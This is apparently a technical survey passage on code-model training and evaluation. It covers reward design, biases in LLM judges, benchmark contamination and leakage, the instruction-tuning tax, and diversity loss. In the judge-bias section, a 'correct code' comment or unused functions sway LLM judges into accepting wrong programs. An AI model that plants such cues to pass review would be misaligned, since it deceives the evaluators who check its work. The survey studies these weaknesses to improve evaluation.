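Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to code, but they use online reinforcement learning instead of DPO and include only items that a program can check. They start with 1,565 programming problems with solutions and tests, and 27 instruction templates, such as a limit on the length of variable names. A language model adds one instruction at a time and adapts the solution to it. The pipeline accepts the new version only if the solution still passes its tests and obeys every instruction so far, which proves that the instructions don't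 contradict each other. It stops adding instructions once the model being trained fails. After each round of training, it tightens the templates that have become too easy.

The reward is

$$r = f + g + 2fg,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the share of instructions it obeys. For the bookings page, suppose that $g$ covers only the function names and the length of the explanation. Answer A works but breaks both rules, so it gets 1. Answer B obeys both but gets the total wrong, so it also gets 1. A page that did everything would get 4. The last term makes it much more rewarding to combine the two goals than to achieve either alone.

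After three rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct met every instruction in 61.4% of IFEvalCode requests, up from 28.0%. On CodeIF it rose from 7.2% to 30.1%. However, the share of IFEvalCode answers that both met every instruction and passed the tests rose only from 15.2% to 25.7%. For Seed-Coder-8B, that share rose from 29.0% to 31.4%, even though its score for following instructions rose by 14 points. Most of the improvement was therefore in answers that followed the instructions but failed the tests.

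This approach can't teach a model to write a clear explanation or arrange a page sensibly, because no program in the pipeline can score those qualities. An LLM judge or a person still has to score them.

### The order of answers and notes about them

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested how easily irrelevant information sways a judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose between a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem. In some runs the prompt included a note about the program shown first, but the code was the same in every run.

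| Note about the first program | Right choice if the correct program is first (%) | Right choice if it is second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| A refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| An extended, detailed response | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| From the judge's own model family | 67.4 | 73.9 |

Without any note, the judge favoured whichever program came second. It chose the first program more often when a note called that program refined, and less often when the note called it long and detailed. This judge was a small model, but a GPT model was also vulnerable. Its accuracy at recognising correct unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note mentioned the correct answer's rich formatting and trivia.

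Zhao and colleagues recommend judging each pair in both orders, as CodeArena does. A stricter version discards any pair for which the verdict changes. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter version to 13 judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, using about 500 real choices by developers in each of three settings. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, agreeing with the developer in 68.1% of its consistent verdicts. On edits to existing code, no judge exceeded 56.1%, barely better than chance.

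Discarding pairs also loses a substantial share of the data. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy over all the completions was 55.6%. If that figure counts a changed verdict as wrong, as the published numbers suggest, the rule would discard about 18% of the completions and 28% of the edits. Even among people, the majority of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time, in samples of 30 examples per setting.

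### Length, comments and family resemblance

In the chat setting, Mittal and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred longer explanations of the code while developers preferred shorter ones. CodeArena also uses a judge, GPT-4o, to compare chat answers, and the CodeArena paper describes missing explanations as a major weakness of open code models. Some of the gap between open and closed models may therefore come from GPT-4o preferring longer explanations than developers do. Judging each pair of answers in both orders does not correct for this, because the order does not affect their length.

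Comments can also mislead a judge. In *Don't Judge a Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether single programs were correct, then added a comment at the top that said "correct code". On Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 92.2% of correct programs with the comment, up from 84.7%, but caught 51.0% of wrong ones, down from 63.1%. Unused code had a similar effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which caught 46.7% of wrong programs, down from 63.5%, after the researchers added eight functions that the program never called.

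When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict, the average effect of the misleading changes to wrong programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1. But its accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running tests, where possible, avoids this trade-off, and it also gave better training labels in the STEP-KTODER experiments.

A simpler precaution is to delete the comments before judging correctness. Liu and colleagues did this for the code-judging models they trained, and included every training pair in both orders. If the request asks for comments, the checklist can have a separate item for them, and the judge can score the other items on code with the comments removed.

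Favouritism towards a judge's own family is harder to establish, because a judge may favour the same style as the model whose answers it prefers. For general text, *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, while older Claude models showed almost no such bias. For code, *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between anonymous solutions to MBPP problems. Claude Haiku picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek picked Claude's in about 64% of the same pairs.

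Much of that difference came from documentation. When only one of two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers gave all the code the same style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own code.

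## Evol-Instruct and HumanEval, when synthetic tasks repeat the test

Unit tests avoid the biases of an LLM judge, but a test score can still mislead if the training data included the same task, because the model may reproduce a memorised solution instead of generating a new one. This overlap is known as contamination. Developers of synthetic data rarely copy a benchmark on purpose, and many search their data for exact copies, but reworded test tasks are much harder to find.

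### How a test task gets into the data

A teacher model may have learned the test during its own training. To look for signs of this, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at Cohere gave a commercial model the openings of HumanEval tasks, cut off before the instructions made sense (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024). One prompt ended right after the request to check whether a string is "happy". The model supplied HumanEval's own invented rule, that the string has at least three letters and any three letters in a row are all different. A teacher that has learned the test this well may reproduce one of its tasks when a pipeline prompts it for a new exercise.

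The seed may also resemble a test task. OSS-Instruct and *SelfCodeAlign* build their tasks from open-source code, and Matton and colleagues found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times in public GitHub repositories. A teacher given one of these copies as a seed could easily recreate the original task.

Rewriting a task to make it harder can leave it recognisably the same. HumanEval's `x_or_y` returns `x` if a number is prime and `y` if it is not. In an open Evol-Instruct collection of 110,000 examples, the closest task has a wordier description and asks for C++ instead of Python, but it keeps the function's name and both worked examples, including `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)` giving 34. Another task in the collection takes HumanEval's `make_a_pile`, which counts stones in a pile, and adds one parameter. Two people are very unlikely to invent the same names and numbers independently. The match doesn't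 show whether somebody used the HumanEval task as a seed or the teacher model reproduced it from its training data.

Even if no test task enters the training data, developers can fit the data to a benchmark by choosing the version that scores best on it. The *Magicoder* and *Tree-of-Evolution* teams both made some choices using HumanEval+. If a team tries five equally good versions, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Matton and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

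Companies that sell access to a model may also collect test tasks when they sample customer requests for later training. People run benchmarks through these services, sometimes with reworded tasks.

### A new test that did not improve

Matton and colleagues had people write a new benchmark, LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), to test models on tasks that could not have been in their training data. It has 161 short Python tasks in the style of HumanEval. The writers had experience in programming contests and were not allowed to copy from the web or from a language model. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposed tasks for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

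The team then added the Evol-Instruct data to the fine-tuning of Command R Refresh, one of Cohere's models. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its LBPP score did not change. One would expect this if the data mainly taught the model HumanEval's own tasks. The team also compared the text of the tasks and found that most HumanEval prompts closely resembled an example in the Evol-Instruct data, while LBPP's prompts were less similar to the data.

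However, LBPP is also much harder. Its writers had to come up with problems that a strong internal model at Cohere could not solve. Practice on easy exercises could make a model better at easy exercises in general without raising its LBPP score. The published version of Command R Refresh solved 71% of HumanEval and 35% of LBPP. With 161 tasks, the standard error at 35% is nearly four points, so a gain as small as the one on MBPP could go unnoticed. A new test as easy as HumanEval would have better separated the effect of leakage from that of difficulty.

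Leakage may also help explain why WizardCoder gained much more on HumanEval+ than on MBPP+. But StarCoder2-Instruct showed the same imbalance without any Evol-Instruct data, so leakage from that source cannot be the whole explanation.

LBPP is no longer a clean test. Cohere published it in 2024, and Matton and colleagues expected it to leak over time, as the older benchmarks had.

### Why a ten-word filter misses a paraphrase

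Before training Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's team removed text that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark. This is an n-gram filter, where an n-gram is a run of *n* words. It works well on copies. Now take two wordings of one task (both invented):

> Write a function that takes a list of words and returns the longest one. If several words are equally long, return the first. Return None for an empty list.

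> Given some strings in a list, find the one with the most characters. When there is a tie, pick whichever appears earliest, and give back None if the list has no items.

The same program solves both tasks, but the longest run of words they share is "a list". The filter would keep the second wording even if the first were in the benchmark. A lighter paraphrase would also get through, since changing every tenth word is enough to avoid a ten-word match. Matching shorter runs would catch more paraphrases but also more unrelated text. Even a ten-word match can remove an unrelated task just because it and a benchmark task both begin "Write a function that takes a list of integers and returns".

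Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how badly such filters fail in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model rewrite HumanEval's tasks and solutions, then mixed 100 rewritten pairs with 100 random ones and tested how well several methods could tell them apart. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that match) and recall (the share of matching pairs that the method flags), on which a perfect method scores 1.

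| Method | Exact copies | Reworded Python | Translated to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word filter | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from Code Llama | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last method uses embeddings to find the training examples nearest to a test task, and GPT-4 then judges whether they match.

Code Llama 13B scored 36.0% on HumanEval before training and 81.1% after training on the reworded Python tasks, above the 67.0% the paper gives for GPT-4. Training only on C translations raised the score from 36.0% to 48.2%. This is an extreme case because the model trained only on rewritten versions of the test, whereas an ordinary dataset might contain a few such tasks among tens of thousands.

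Yang and colleagues searched real datasets with the GPT-4 method and found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval tasks, or 12.8% of the benchmark, in Code Alpaca. One asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to `n`, the same task as HumanEval's `sum_to_n`. They also found 13 in an Evol-Instruct dataset of 78,000 examples. For Code Alpaca, they checked only the nearest training example for each test task, so they may have missed others.

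The share of a benchmark that appears in a dataset is a poor guide to how much the dataset inflates the score. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on several public datasets for their XCoder study, Code Alpaca gave the lowest HumanEval score, 30.5%, despite overlapping with 21 of the benchmark's tasks. The model trained on it also solved nothing on LiveCodeBench, so the data was probably just poor.

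### Removing the repeats and training again

Removing leaked tasks and retraining is a better way to measure how much they raise scores. Wang and colleagues did this with three datasets. For each HumanEval task, they found the training example that shared the largest fraction of the task's n-grams, then averaged these fractions over the benchmark. The average was around 5% for most public datasets, but 43.2% for the Evol-Instruct data that *Magicoder* used and 30.5% for Code-Feedback, another synthetic dataset. (For the third, Codefuse-Evol-Instruct, the figure is above 30% in the paper's text but 8.9% in its table.) The team removed enough examples to bring all three down to about 5%, then trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each.

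| Dataset | Examples removed | HumanEval (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder's Evol-Instruct data | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

Removing about 2,200 examples from Code-Feedback led the model to solve 12 fewer HumanEval problems but did not lower its LiveCodeBench score, which is the pattern leakage should produce. Wang and colleagues describe all three datasets as showing this pattern, but filtering the other two lowered LiveCodeBench scores about as much as HumanEval scores. In those two cases, the filter may have removed useful training examples, or the changes may be due to chance.

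The experiment probably understates the leakage, since it used n-grams to find the examples to remove. Reworded tasks would have stayed in the "clean" data, and the team suspects that some did, because the cleaned Evol-Instruct datasets still had the highest HumanEval scores.

### Degrees of overlap

Whether two tasks are "the same" is not always a yes-or-no matter. For *TRACER* (May 2026), Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) defined four labels for a pair of tasks, three for degrees of overlap and one for none. Suppose that the test task is to return the longest word in a list, or the first of them if there is a tie. The training tasks here are invented:

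| Label | Meaning | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | The same solution works for both | Find the string with the most characters, taking the earliest if tied |
| Nearly identical | A minor variant | Return the longest word and its length |
| Shared logic | A different goal, but the same core method | Given towns and their populations, return the largest town |
| Unrelated | No meaningful overlap | Reverse a string |

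The TRACER pipeline assigns the labels in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task in a standard format that states the goal, input, output and constraints.
2. An embedding model gives each pair a similarity score. Pairs at 0.9 or above count as functionally identical, and pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated.
3. A language model compares the pairs in between and picks one of the four labels.
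4. A language model looks for trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, and the pipeline drops any pair that contains one.

In the experiments, the second step cut the number of pairs the language model had to compare from about 172,000 to about 13,500, and the cost from $1,636 to $129.

Two of the researchers labelled 540 pairs by hand to test the pipeline. TRACER, run with GPT-5 and counting all three degrees of overlap as contamination, had a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.92. The GPT-4 method from the rephrased-samples study, also run with GPT-5, had perfect precision but a recall of 0.17, for an F1 of 0.29.

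That comparison is unduly harsh on the older method, which looks for rewordings of a task. Only 29 of the 265 overlapping pairs were functionally identical, while 108 were nearly identical and 128 only shared some logic. A recall of 0.17 means the older method flagged about 45 of these pairs, more than the 29 true rewordings. Much of TRACER's advantage therefore comes from a broader definition of contamination.

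The boundaries between the labels are also unclear. The paper's example of shared logic pairs a request for the longest string in a list with the same request plus a rule for ties, which looks more like a minor variant. In the sample that Di and colleagues inspected, more than a third of GPT-5's errors were confusions between neighbouring labels.

Di and colleagues drew the pairs for hand-labelling only from those with a similarity score above 0.5. Nearly all possible pairs of a test task and a training task are unrelated, and the cutoff saved people from labelling the most obviously unrelated ones. About half of the labelled pairs overlapped in some way, but because of this selection, the figure does not mean that half of HumanEval or half of any training set is contaminated.

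### When overlap is innocent

Beginners' exercises ask for a limited range of short programs. If a teacher writes 100,000 Python tasks of a few lines each, some will match HumanEval even if the teacher has never seen it. TRACER's last step is meant to account for such matches, and it removed 19% of the pairs that the pipeline had marked as contaminated. It would probably also remove the `sum_to_n` match in Code Alpaca, which Yang and colleagues count as contamination.

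Programs can match even when their tasks differ. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two large collections of training text for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, using both a character-by-character comparison and a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. They found perfect matches in The Pile for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and in The Stack for 18.9%. But one MBPP solution, which counts the positive numbers in a list, perfectly matched a function that counts values of zero or less, because the two have the same structure and the detector ignored the direction of the inequality.

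Models score higher on problems whose solutions were in their training data, whether or not the overlap is innocent. The 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions appeared in that dataset and 33.8% of the rest. The problems it had seen were not inherently easier, since CodeGen-NL, a model trained on The Pile, solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall.

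A model can also apply what it learns from a near-duplicate to other tasks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found an equivalent of every MBPP problem. Their definition of an equivalent is broad and includes training tasks that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. Standard decontamination methods, applied together, removed only 0.57% of these matches.

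The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or reworded duplicates of half of MBPP, with answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Training data | MBPP, same half (%) | MBPP, other half (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar tasks, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

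Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly improved the model's scores on those same tasks. Training on reworded duplicates also improved its scores on the rest of MBPP, and improved its HumanEval score even more. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the sizes of these gains are approximate. Memorisation can't explain the whole gain, because the model also improved on tasks that weren't in its training data. However, it may have learned only to write short Python functions of the kind both benchmarks contain, which is a much narrower skill than a high score suggests.

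### Does contamination change which model is best?

Riddell and colleagues removed the suspect problems from HumanEval and MBPP and rescored three models. All three did worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Matton and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which the ranking of 28 models changed between HumanEval and LBPP. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth.

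The two findings can be reconciled. Riddell and colleagues compared three models whose scores were far apart. On MBPP, StarCoderBase led Pythia by 23.8 points before the cleaning and still led by 13.9 after the strictest version of it. The researchers say that a general conclusion would need more models. Matton and colleagues compared many models with similar scores, whose order changes easily. Their published rankings are also very similar overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. LBPP is harder than HumanEval as well as newer, so a model could rank lower on LBPP because it is weaker on hard problems, not because it had already seen HumanEval's easier ones.

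The results of Wang and colleagues matter more for choosing training data. Even after cleaning, training on Magicoder's Evol-Instruct data gave a score 9.2 points higher than training on Code-Feedback on HumanEval, but 1.8 points lower on LiveCodeBench, so a developer who looked only at HumanEval would pick the dataset that does worse on LiveCodeBench.

### Dated tests and SWE-bench Verified

With synthetic data, the dates on LiveCodeBench's problems protect against leakage only if the problems are newer than both the student's and the teacher's training data. A student whose base training ended in 2023 can still learn a 2024 problem from a teacher that trained in 2025. Dates could also help to estimate how much overlap to expect without leakage, by measuring how often Code Alpaca's tasks closely match contest problems from 2025. Code Alpaca came out in 2023, so those problems cannot have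 leaked into it.

SWE-bench Verified offers no such protection. It has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 well-known Python projects, and the developers' fixes have been public for years. OpenAI describes its check for leakage in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5 received each task with its solution and had 15 turns to elicit details that another model had memorised, while a judge checked that GPT-5 did not give the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini gave the exact change to a validation rule when asked for a task by its number. OpenAI published selected examples and no overall rate, so the article shows that leakage happened but not how widespread it is.

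In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), human experts revealed each task to a model a little at a time and noted anything the model mentioned that they had not yet shown it. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and recall of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%. The first figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well might guess. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), earlier work found that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside it.

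Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points across four models, and renaming caused most of the drop. Part of that loss may not come from exposure to the benchmark, since familiarity with Django, a popular web framework, is a legitimate skill that no longer helps when every name changes. As a control, the team disguised 110 newer tasks, released after GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. That supports the leakage explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

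Anthropic still reported results on this family of benchmarks in 2026 but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), excluded problems that Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of having memorised. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of leakage in SWE-bench Pro and at first recommended it as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken, with tests that rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones.

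### Base models that can recite the test

Cleaning the instruction data does not help if the base model has already memorised the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four open base models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them continue generating text after they had answered. Some reproduced the next questions in the benchmark. A HumanEval task counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full description and reference solution, apart from differences in spacing and capitalisation. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", compared with 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

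The team also recomputed the scores with every leaked task marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from the highest of the four to the lowest. The lower score does not measure ERNIE's ability, because a model may be able to solve a task it has also memorised. But HumanEval is useless for judging instruction data used to tune this base model, because a higher score after tuning may only mean that the model has become better at reproducing memorised answers. Such a model could also pass test tasks on to its students if it were used as a teacher.

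Some newer tests also seem to be leaking. The same researchers ran two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the set of long command-line tasks that Artificial Analysis now uses. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules while working that appear only in the hidden tests, and the older Kimi K3 did so on one. A language model counted these cases, and a few may be good guesses. For example, on a task that asks for four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces, but a harmony textbook would give similar ranges. Guesswork is a less likely explanation for an earlier experiment on Kimi K3.1, in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

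## The instruction-tuning tax and other losses of range

Leaked test tasks can raise a model's score without making it better at programming. Tuning can also make a model worse at work the test leaves out, even as its score rises. Instruction data mostly teaches a model to write complete answers to requests, so tuning can make it worse at adding the line or two that a programmer needs to fit the code around the cursor. Chang and colleagues call this loss the instruction-tuning tax. A tuned model can also solve more problems but with less varied solutions.

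### Base and tuned models on the same tasks

Chang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four Qwen2.5-Coder models and three DeepSeek-Coder models. Three of their five benchmarks test infilling. HumanEval Infilling removes one line from a short function, ClassEval-Infilling removes one line from a Python class, and SAFIM removes blocks, conditions or library calls from programs in four languages. The other two test completion, where the model continues a function from its first line and description. Both versions of each model received the infilling tasks in the marker-token format used in base training, not as chat requests.

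The table gives the scores before and after tuning, in per cent.

| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval-Infilling | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
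| Qwen 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | – | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 27.2 → 28.3 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | – | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

The two empty cells are for DeepSeek 1.3B and 6.7B, whose published scores contradict their results on McNemar's test. The team used this test to compare the number of tasks only the base model solved with the number only the tuned model solved. For Qwen 14B on HumanEval Infilling, the counts are 200 and 10, and the difference of 190 tasks out of 1,033 matches the fall in score from 73.3% to 54.9%. For DeepSeek 1.3B, the published scores fall from 62.0% to 24.1%, a loss of about 390 tasks, but the paired counts are 48 and 103, a net gain of 55 for the tuned model. DeepSeek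 6.7B has the same problem, so neither model's results can support a claim in either direction.

The large gain for Qwen 1.5B on HumanEval Infilling is also doubtful, because the base score of 43.4% probably reflects the test setup more than the model. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.1% for the same base model on a sample of similar tasks, even with the functions' descriptions removed.

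The evidence for a tax is stronger on the other two infilling benchmarks. All seven models got worse on ClassEval-Infilling, though a correct line worded differently from the reference counts as a failure there. Six got worse on SAFIM, and within each family the larger models lost more. Every model improved at completion, but the gains are uncertain for the two larger DeepSeek models because their base versions did slightly better in the paired counts on BigCodeBench.

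### Surplus code or lost skill

DeepSeek 33B may fall to 11.0% on SAFIM because its output doesn't fit the gap. Lost knowledge would not easily explain the drop, since the same tuned model still restores 79.5% of the missing lines in ClassEval. The mismatch could arise when the missing line is `total = sum(numbers)` in the earlier `average` function and a tuned model writes the whole function again, starting with `def average(numbers):`. The code it writes is right, but the outer function then has no `total` to divide, so the program crashes.

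Two of the researchers read samples of 50 failures and sorted them by cause. Most were wrong code, surplus code or prose mixed into the program. Surplus code caused 10% of the Qwen 7B base model's failures on HumanEval Infilling and 48% of the tuned model's. Multiplying such shares by each model's failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many tasks each cause cost, as a percentage of all tasks:

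| Model and benchmark | Wrong code | Surplus code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval Infilling | 23 → 20 | 3 → 18 |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 41 → 38 | 11 → 12 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 36 → 32 | 4 → 44 |

With samples this small, the estimates could easily be off by five points or more. Some of the programs with surplus code would presumably have failed without it too. Still, wrong code did not become more common in any of the three cases, and surplus code accounts for nearly all of the two large losses.

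Some of the improvement in completion has a similar cause. Irrelevant text accounted for 52% of the Qwen 7B base model's failures on ClassEval completion, but only 6% of the tuned model's. The base models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 36% and 38% on this task, which suggests that something other than programming skill limited the larger ones. Qwen 14B's rise from 36.1% to 63.6% therefore probably overstates how much better it became at writing methods.

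A further experiment tests whether the infilling skill is still there. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, asked tuned Qwen models to fill gaps through ordinary chat requests. They scored the raw output, then scored it again after a script had cut it to fit. Finally, they trained the models on infilling, using about a million examples that a language model had made by splitting Python functions into three parts. The single-line scores on HumanEval Infilling were:

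| Model | Raw (%) | Cut to one line (%) | After infilling training, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, tuned | 47.1 | 53.3 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 14B, tuned | 43.9 | 46.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 32B, tuned | 74.7 | 77.0 | 94.8 |

Cutting the output helped only a little. The script keeps the first line that is not blank or a comment, so it keeps the wrong line when an answer begins by repeating the function's first line. After infilling training, the instruction-tuned models did slightly better than base models with the same training (91.7% against 87.0% at 14B). Instruction tuning evidently did no lasting damage, but the models may have lost the skill and relearned it, since a million examples are enough to teach it again.

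### Twelve checkpoints of a Magicoder-style retraining

Chang and colleagues tracked when each skill changes as they trained the Qwen 7B base model on Magicoder's two datasets, first 75,000 OSS-Instruct examples and then 110,000 Evol-Instruct examples. They tested the model at 12 points during training, and five of these show the main changes. All scores are percentages.

| Point in training | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion | HumanEval+ | DS-1000 |
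|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.0 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 35.9 | – | – |
| 5% of OSS-Instruct | 72.2 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 | 75.6 | 12.7 |
| All of OSS-Instruct | 71.4 | 46.9 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 74.4 | 14.6 |
| 20% of Evol-Instruct | 69.5 | 50.5 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 76.8 | 33.2 |
| 40% of Evol-Instruct | 70.5 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 57.1 | 73.2 | 35.6 |
| All of Evol-Instruct | 70.1 | 45.3 | 27.9 | 59.3 | 78.0 | 37.9 |

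The HumanEval+ score came close to its final level after fewer than 4,000 examples. The DS-1000 score hardly changed until training on the second dataset began, then more than doubled. The average score on the three infilling benchmarks fell about 2% from the base model's level, compared with about 8% for Alibaba's own tuned 7B model. Training on public instruction data alone therefore caused a fairly small instruction-tuning tax in this experiment.

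The SAFIM scores also point more to an unstable output format than to a lost skill. The score fell to 37.4%, then recovered to 48.2% after another 22,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. SAFIM has 17,720 tasks, so the choice of tasks can explain less than one percentage point of this change.

The largest loss was on BigCodeBench completion, where the score fell by 12 points, mostly during the second stage. Alibaba's tuning raised the same score, so the drop is specific to this data or training procedure. The paper's summary obscures the drop by averaging BigCodeBench with ClassEval, which rose by 23 points. It also gives the base model's average for completion as 43.0%, although the two scores average 37.8%.

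### How repeated selection removes rare answers

Even a model with no format problems can become narrower when developers train it on its own output. Suppose a model answers the `longest_word` request with `max` 70% of the time, a loop 25% and recursion 5%, and all three programs work. A pipeline samples two programs per request, keeps the one a judge prefers, and trains the next model to reproduce the resulting mix. The judge always prefers `max` to a loop and a loop to recursion.

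A recursive program now survives only if both samples are recursive, which happens with probability $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. The mix changes like this:

| | `max` | Loop | Recursion | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Round 1 | 91% | 8.75% | 0.25% | 1.4 |
| Round 2 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0006% | 1.05 |

The last column is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of kind $i$. It would be 3 if the three kinds were equally common and 1 if only one were left. The Vendi score, a common measure of diversity, extends this to programs that are partly alike. It replaces the shares with the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1.

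Chance can remove rare answers even without a judge. When 5% of programs are recursive, a random sample of 20 will contain none 36% of the time, and a model that learned only from that sample would not learn to write one. Keeping some of the original data prevents this. If half the training data in every round kept the original 70/25/5 mix, recursion would settle at about 2.5% despite the judge.

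### Five rounds of iterative instruction tuning

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder version of this loop, using mathematics and science questions instead of code. In each of five rounds, a model wrote 500 new questions, and GPT-5 mini checked the answers. The team added these to the human-written data and all earlier synthetic data, then retrained the original model on the combined set. They used five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

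Adding 2,500 Self-Instruct questions to the human data made the data slightly worse. Models trained on the combined data ended with average scores slightly above where they started, but 0.5 to 0.9 points below those of models trained on the human data alone.

The researchers also estimated how well Llama 3 8B had mastered separate skills, based on which questions it answered correctly. After training on synthetic data, the model got better at money problems, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra, which it had handled poorly. They call this a polarisation of competence. The estimates, which the researchers describe as a heuristic, rely on a language model to label the skills each question needs.

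Their remedy, KITE, has two parts. The model writes questions aimed at its weak skills, and the sampler multiplies each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75, which shifts sampling towards less likely tokens. In the example above with three kinds of program, this would raise recursion from 5% to about 9%. The pipeline then samples ten answers to each question and keeps the questions whose answers disagree moderately, since full agreement suggests that the model would learn little from the question and wild disagreement suggests that the question is too hard.

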